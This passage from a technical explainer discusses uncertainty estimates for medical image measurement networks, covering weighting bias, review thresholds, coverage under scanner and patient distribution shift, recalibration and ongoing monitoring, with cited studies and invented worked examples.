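Weighting increased statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference between groups. With 160 people per group, power rose from 0.495 to 0.736 for Alzheimer's patients against healthy controls, and from 0.143 to 0.836 for people with early memory impairment and signs of Alzheimer's. A rough calculation suggests that matching these increases without weights would take about 1.8 times as many people for the first and about eleven times as many for the second.

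The second increase is too large to attribute to better precision alone. Chen and colleagues observe that the impaired group contained unusually high volumes with low weights. Reducing the influence of these volumes lowers the group's average and widens its difference from the controls. The weights removed an error if the high volumes were segmentation failures, but they created part of the difference if the volumes were correct. Manual outlines of these cases would show whether the volumes were correct.

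Chen and colleagues checked for false positives by splitting healthy controls into two random groups, and found no excess. But both groups have the same relation between volume and weight, so the check can't detect this kind of bias. The results also depended heavily on the choice of weights. Weighting by the inverse of the relative standard deviation instead of the variance reduced power in the Alzheimer's comparison to 0.140, well below the result without weights.

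### How weights can bias a study

The formula above is for repeated measurements of one quantity, but people really do differ. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of true values between people. The efficient weight for estimating a population average is then

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\tau^2 + v_i}.$$

If the differences between people are much larger than the measurement errors, these weights are nearly equal. Using $1/v_i$ alone, as Chen and colleagues did, gives far too much influence to the people who are easiest to measure.

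This matters most when the uncertainty is correlated with the measurement itself, as it was with body size in the UK Biobank networks. For example, if 80 people have 3 litres of visceral fat with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 20 people have 8 litres with a standard deviation of 0.4, the true average is 4.0 litres. Weighting by $1/v_i$ gives 3.08 litres, because each person with 8 litres counts a sixteenth as much as a person with 3. Including $\tau^2$, which is 4 here, gives 3.97 litres.

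Disease can have the same effect. If the sickest patients have the smallest hippocampi and the most uncertain scans, the mildest cases get the most weight and the disease looks less harmful than it is. Higher uncertainty in all patients would not by itself bias a simple comparison of two group averages, because each scan's weight matters only relative to the others in its group.

A study that uses weights should therefore include the variance between people and also report the unweighted result. If the two results differ, the next step is to plot the weights against the measurement within each group. A clear trend suggests the weights have changed which people the study describes.

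### Setting a threshold for human review

Choosing which scans a person should check requires a limit on the number of scans to review, a maximum acceptable error and a measured miss rate. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable errors that go unchecked because they fall below the review threshold.

The acceptable error depends on how the measurement will be used. If the errors are Gaussian, we can use a mean-variance network's predicted standard deviation to calculate the chance of an unacceptable error. When errors of more than 0.5 litres are unacceptable, a predicted standard deviation of 0.265 litres means a 5.9% chance, while 0.15 litres means less than 0.1%. Review is worthwhile when this chance exceeds the time a review takes divided by the time a missed error wastes. If checking a scan takes one minute and a missed error wastes an hour, the threshold is 1/60, about 1.7%. The calculation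 needs well-calibrated variances, and heavy tails would make the true chances higher.

To measure the miss rate, someone has to check a random sample of scans, regardless of their uncertainty. Checking only the flagged scans shows how many were flagged wrongly, but not how many errors were missed. In the invented example below, a team checks a random 1,000 of its 30,000 scans, finds 20 unacceptable errors, and calculates how many of them different uncertainty thresholds would have caught.

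| Share flagged | Errors caught in the sample | Miss rate | Reviews for 30,000 scans | Errors left in 30,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 of 20 | 70% | 300 | 420 |
| 5% | 14 of 20 | 30% | 1,500 | 180 |
| 20% | 18 of 20 | 10% | 6,000 | 60 |

If the team had time for only 300 reviews, it would leave 420 errors in the data. It would then have to find more time, accept larger errors or improve the ranking. Earlier reviews remove more errors. Going from 300 to 1,500 reviews removes 240, while the next 4,500 reviews remove only 120.

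The miss rates are also imprecise because they are based on only 20 errors. Missing 6 of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 12% to 54%. Finding no errors in a small sample of unflagged scans is also weak evidence that such errors are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged scans have unacceptable errors, the team would have to check about 300 of them and find no such errors.

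What happens to the flagged scans matters as much as the threshold. If a reviewer corrects the measurements, flagging many large or sick people takes extra time but does no harm. Deleting their scans has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero.

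## What happens when scanners, patients or images change

A scaling factor or review threshold that works on one hospital's scans may stop working when the hospital buys a new scanner. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. A change in patients can also cause distribution shift. Bargagna, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *A probabilistic deep learning approach for choroid plexus segmentation*, tuned an ensemble on brain scans of 12 adults. It worked well on other adults, but its accuracy fell in children.

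### Why each safeguard can fail

Suppose a new scanner makes fat look slightly brighter, so a network trained on the old scanner overestimates visceral fat by 0.3 litres on average. On the old scanner, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.15 litres, and the predicted variance matched this spread. Nothing in training linked brighter fat to larger errors, so the predicted variance may not change. If it doesn't, the "95%" interval of ± 0.29 litres will contain the true value only 48% of the time.

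An ensemble's members share a design and training data, so the brighter fat may cause similar errors in all of them, which their disagreement would not reveal. If five networks overestimate by 0.28 to 0.32 litres, their disagreement adds only about 0.0002 to a predicted variance of 0.0225.

Scaling factors and conformal intervals calibrated on the old scanner are still fitted to that scanner's errors. The conformal guarantee no longer applies, because the new scans are not exchangeable with the old ones.

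Coverage can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if the network measures each kind of patient as well as before. In the invented test set used earlier, coverage was 96.7% for people of typical size and 80% for very large people. At a clinic where half the patients are very large, the same intervals would cover about 88%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this effect by resampling a familiar test set. The coverage guarantee failed when only the frequency of each diagnosis changed.

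### A test on eight image collections

The best evidence on image regression comes from a co-author of the UK Biobank body composition study. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, assembled eight collections in which a network predicts one number from a small image. Four are medical:

- **Heart volume on ultrasound.** The networks trained on contracted left ventricles and were tested on filled ones.
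- **Brain tumour area on MRI slices.** A random split of the scans left little shift.
- **Skin lesion area on photographs.** The training images came from Austria and the test images from Australia.
- **Area of cell nuclei on tissue slides.** The test slides came from a different institution, with different preparation and staining.

Two more collections use satellite or aerial images, and two use synthetic images of cells and chairs. Gustafsson and colleagues made versions of the synthetic collections without a shift, and versions whose training data lacked the ends or the middle of the range of values.

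The study compared five methods, using five networks in each ensemble. Every method produced 90% intervals, calibrated on held-out cases resembling the training data. The table shows the percentage of test values inside those intervals.

| Test data | Constant-width conformal | Squared-error ensemble | Mean-variance network | Mean-variance ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
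| Cells, no shift | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cells, ends missing | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Cells, middle missing | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| Chairs, no shift | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Chairs, ends missing | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| Chairs, middle missing | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| Heart volume | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| Brain tumours | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Skin lesions | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
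| Cell nuclei | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Regional wealth | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Buildings | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

All five methods were well calibrated without a shift, but under a shift none reached 90% coverage on any of the six real collections. The mean-variance ensemble had the best coverage on heart volume, skin lesions and buildings, but the worst on cell nuclei. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why the methods with variable-width intervals did so badly on cell nuclei. The networks may have predicted variances that were too small on the differently stained slides, which would not affect constant-width intervals because their width does not depend on a predicted variance.

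When the chair training set left out the ends of the angle range, the remaining angles covered two thirds of the test range. If the intervals kept 90% coverage inside the training range and missed every angle outside it, overall coverage would be 60%. Actual coverage was 61% to 66%, so the intervals contained few of the angles outside the training range.

Coverage fell gradually as Gustafsson and colleagues increased the shift in steps, and it tended to be worst where the average error had grown most. The heart test is somewhat artificial, since a hospital is unlikely to train a network only on contracted hearts. The skin and tissue tests are closer to what happens when a hospital uses a network trained elsewhere.

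### Refusing to measure unfamiliar images

Selective prediction means giving no answer when an uncertainty score is above a threshold. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold so that the network would answer for 95% of the familiar validation images. The most successful score was an out-of-distribution score, which estimates how much a new image differs from the training images. They fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the network's internal features for the training images, and rejected new images whose features had low density under that mixture.

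| Test data | Coverage before | Coverage of the images kept | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, ends missing | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| Chairs, middle missing | 69% | 91% | 65% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 60% | 91% |
| Buildings | 70% | 77% | 65% |

Rejecting images by this score restored almost perfect coverage on the synthetic images but did little on the real ones. Judging by the figures, the intervals for heart volume would have contained the true value for about 68% of the rejected images, compared with 75% of the images kept. The network could therefore measure many of the rejected images about as well as the rest.

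Other scores were generally less successful. On cells with the middle missing, rejecting images by predicted variance removed under 3% of them and left coverage at about 65%. On heart volume, rejecting 31% of the images by disagreement between ensemble members lowered coverage from 80% to 76%.

Results for classification are similarly mixed. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), whose tests included cancer images from another hospital system, found that as the shift grew, accuracy on the retained cases fell further below what an ideal ranking would achieve. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, rejecting images by an ensemble's uncertainty consistently improved the remaining predictions under a shift. However, that study used changes in resolution as a stand-in for a change of equipment, and real changes could be harder to handle. Rejecting uncertain images is still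 worth trying, but coverage needs to be checked separately on the images that are kept.

### Later results on regression

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) confirmed the main result with 12 methods on seven engineering data sets. On familiar data, the nominal 95% intervals from conformal methods contained at least 94.6% of the true values. Under the hardest shifts, such as concrete older than any in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. Ensembles underestimated their errors but still ranked them well, so they could remain useful for choosing which predictions to review.

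Tuning the methods on familiar data did not help under the hardest shifts. Improvement on familiar validation data had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with improvement on the shifted data. The data were not images, but the result is a good reason not to choose a method for a new hospital by its validation score at the old one.

Ernsting, Winter and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in their brain-age study, *From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability*. They added conformal calibration to Hahn and colleagues' network, trained it on the German National Cohort, whose imaging centres use identical scanners, and tested it on four other collections that included scanners from other manufacturers. The typical error rose from 2.92 years in cross-validation to 4.40 years on scans from three London hospitals, but they report that the coverage guarantee still held for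 every participant.

That wording is odd, because a calibrated 90% interval should miss one person in ten. Ernsting and colleagues also describe the intervals as much more conservative after calibration, and intervals that start out too wide can still contain the true values when errors grow somewhat. They report coverage only in a supplementary plot. The study suggests that a moderate change of scanner does not necessarily make the intervals unreliable, but local testing is still needed.

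Ensembles and predicted distributions can also make the measurements themselves more robust. *Uncertainty quantification for White Matter Hyperintensity segmentation detects silent failures* (Philps, Valdes Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for outlining brain lesions. An ensemble of stochastic segmentation networks gave the best overlap and the smallest volume errors, both on scans similar to the training data and on scans that differed from it.

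### Referral in a thyroid ultrasound study

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete referral system on data from a second source. Five networks estimated the probability that a thyroid nodule was malignant. The system referred an image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed too much or if their average probability was neither low nor high. For the remaining images, it suggested either a biopsy or no biopsy.

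Sadib and colleagues set the thresholds on the original collection and applied them unchanged to the second. The table compares how one policy, designed to let 80% of images pass the disagreement check, performed on both collections. The share of wrong suggestions is calculated from their counts of benign nodules sent for biopsy and malignant nodules not sent.

| | Original collection | Second collection |
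|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 | 614 |
| Malignant | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| AUROC for malignancy | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Referred to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Wrong suggestions among images kept | 4.7% | 36.6% |
| Malignant images with "no biopsy" | 14 of 3,574 | 0 of 236 |

The referral rate doubled, so the system reacted to the change. But more than a third of the suggestions it still made were wrong, and every wrong suggestion was to biopsy a benign nodule. None of its suggestions missed a cancer, which is weak evidence of safety because it suggested "no biopsy" for only six images in the second collection.

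Some of the deterioration comes from the lower share of malignant nodules. With the original error rates, that change alone would have reduced the share of suggested biopsies that were malignant from 95% to about 83%. It fell to 62%, so the networks were also worse at distinguishing malignant nodules from benign ones. The two collections marked the nodules differently, which may have contributed.

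Sadib and colleagues had chosen a stricter policy for their main external test, designed to let only half of the images pass the disagreement check. It referred 84% of the second collection, and 22 of the 100 suggestions it still made were wrong. Comparing this 84% with the 31% in the table, as Sadib and colleagues invite readers to do in their abstract, exaggerates the effect of the shift because the two figures come from different policies.

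On the original collection, uncertainty based on the average class probability was a better referral score than disagreement because it ranked errors better. One network using that score did almost as well as five.

### Few studies measure calibration under shift

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of networks that recognise standard views of a fetus. Only 19 reported calibration, and only 27 tested on data from a centre not used for training. The median calibration error was 0.08 on internal test data and 0.17 on data that differed from it, for example in scanner manufacturer or range of gestational ages.

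These studies concern classification, so their calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, which can't be converted into the coverage of an interval in litres. The two medians may also come from different sets of studies, since a study that measured calibration did not necessarily test it under a shift. Even so, the doubling is in the same direction as the thyroid results, and it is a problem that so few studies tested calibration under a shift.

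### Correcting for a shift without local reference values

A hospital may have thousands of its own scans but no reference values for them. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* describes weighted conformal prediction for this situation. It compares the old and new inputs to estimate

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

and gives each old calibration case the weight $w(x)$. Old cases that resemble the new hospital's patients then have more influence on the interval width.

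The method fails visibly when hardly any old cases resemble the new ones. If a new case has more than 5% of the total weight, its 95% interval becomes infinite, which amounts to giving no answer. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, this happened for 85% of cases under the hardest shifts. On the concrete dataset, the few finite intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

Weighting also assumes that a given image still implies the same range of true values. This is plausible if the new hospital simply has older patients, but false if the new scanner makes the same amount of fat look brighter, which weighting cannot correct. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of gene activity in pancreatic cancer, coverage at a nominal 95% was 84.7% both with and without weighting.

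### Checking a network at a new hospital

Labelled local cases are the more dependable solution. In an invented example, a hospital with two scanners wants to measure visceral fat. Scanner A is the same type as the one used for the training images, and scanner B is from another manufacturer.

The team first draws a random sample of 200 people from each scanner, including any with poor scans, and measures their visceral fat with the same reference method as in the training data. Bias from a different method would look like a network error.

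The team then runs the network unchanged and counts how many reference values fall inside the "95%" intervals. The margin of error for a coverage $c$ measured on $n$ independent cases is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

With 100 cases and a coverage of 95%, the margin of error is ±4.3 percentage points. If 95 of the 100 intervals contain the true value, the real coverage could therefore be 95% or only 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

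| Group | People | Inside the interval | Coverage | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 344 | 86% | ± 3.4 |
| Scanner A | 200 | 188 | 94% | ± 3.3 |
| Scanner B | 200 | 156 | 78% | ± 5.7 |
| Typical body size | 300 | 267 | 89% | ± 3.5 |
| Very large | 100 | 77 | 77% | ± 8.2 |

The intervals work on scanner A but fail on scanner B. Coverage is also low for very large people, but 70 of these 100 people were scanned on scanner B. On scanner A, the intervals covered 28 of the 30 very large people, so the scanner is the more likely cause, though 30 people are too few to be sure. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) similarly warns that, in classification, small samples make results for rare classes unreliable.

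Next, the team randomly assigns 100 people from scanner B to recalibration and the other 100 to a final test. Before widening any intervals, it averages the signed errors of the first 100. Suppose the network overestimates by 0.24 litres on average and its predicted standard deviation is 0.20 litres. If the remaining errors match the predicted variance, subtracting 0.24 litres from every prediction on scanner B would bring coverage close to 95% without changing the width of the intervals. Widening alone would have to make the intervals about 45% wider to reach 95%, and the predictions would still be too high on average.

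After correcting the bias, the team computes the standardised residuals and, following the conformal counting rule, uses the 96th smallest of the 100 absolute values as its new multiplier. It then measures coverage on the other 100 people. If the intervals contain 94 of the 100 values, the true coverage could be from about 87% to 98%. That precision may be enough for a research study, but a clinical decision that depends on the interval would justify a larger sample.

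Recalibration often restores coverage, but the recalibrated output may be too vague to use. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recalibrating on 1,000 cases from an external collection was enough to bring coverage to 94.6%, against a target of 95%. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* reports a network whose sets of possible diagnoses included the correct one in only 75% of cases from a new collection. Recalibrating on 10% of the local labels raised this to 95%, but the share of cases given a single diagnosis fell from 95% to 21%.

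The hospital should therefore decide in advance how wide an interval can be and still be useful. If the recalibrated intervals for scanner B are wider than that, the network needs further training on local scans. After that training, it needs new calibration and test cases, because the old ones no longer represent its errors.

### Monitoring after the first check

A software update or a change in referrals can undo the recalibration, so the team keeps monitoring each scanner. The easiest measure to track is the share of scans above the review threshold, which requires no reference values. *The dashboard says “perfect”*, a study of attacks on computer networks, supports this kind of monitoring. When models were applied to data from another year, the coverage of nominal 90% prediction sets fell to between 2% and 38%. The share of cases without a single clear answer rose in all twelve trials,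 by up to nine times.

The share of flagged scans can stay steady even when something is wrong, since the brighter fat in the first example might not raise any flags. Tracking the average prediction can help, but it takes many scans to reveal a shift. If visceral fat has a standard deviation of 2 litres between people, the average of 200 scans varies by about 0.14 litres by chance, so a shift of 0.3 litres is barely noticeable. With 800 scans the shift is clear, although a change in the patients could also have caused it.

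Scanning the same people on both machines separates the two explanations. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* used this design with 449 tissue slides, each digitised on two scanners. For body scans, 20 volunteers may be enough. If the difference between two predictions for the same person normally has a standard deviation of 0.14 litres, 20 pairs are enough to estimate the average shift to within about 0.06 litres.

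The team should also regularly measure reference values for a small random sample of people. With 50 people per quarter and true coverage of 95%, seven or more values would fall outside their intervals in only about 1% of quarters, so seven is a reasonable alarm level. If coverage dropped to 80%, the alarm would go off within one quarter about 90% of the time. A drop to 90% would trigger it in only 23% of quarters, so the team should also pool results over a year. After an alarm, the team should stop reporting intervals for that scanner until it has found the cause and repeated the local check.
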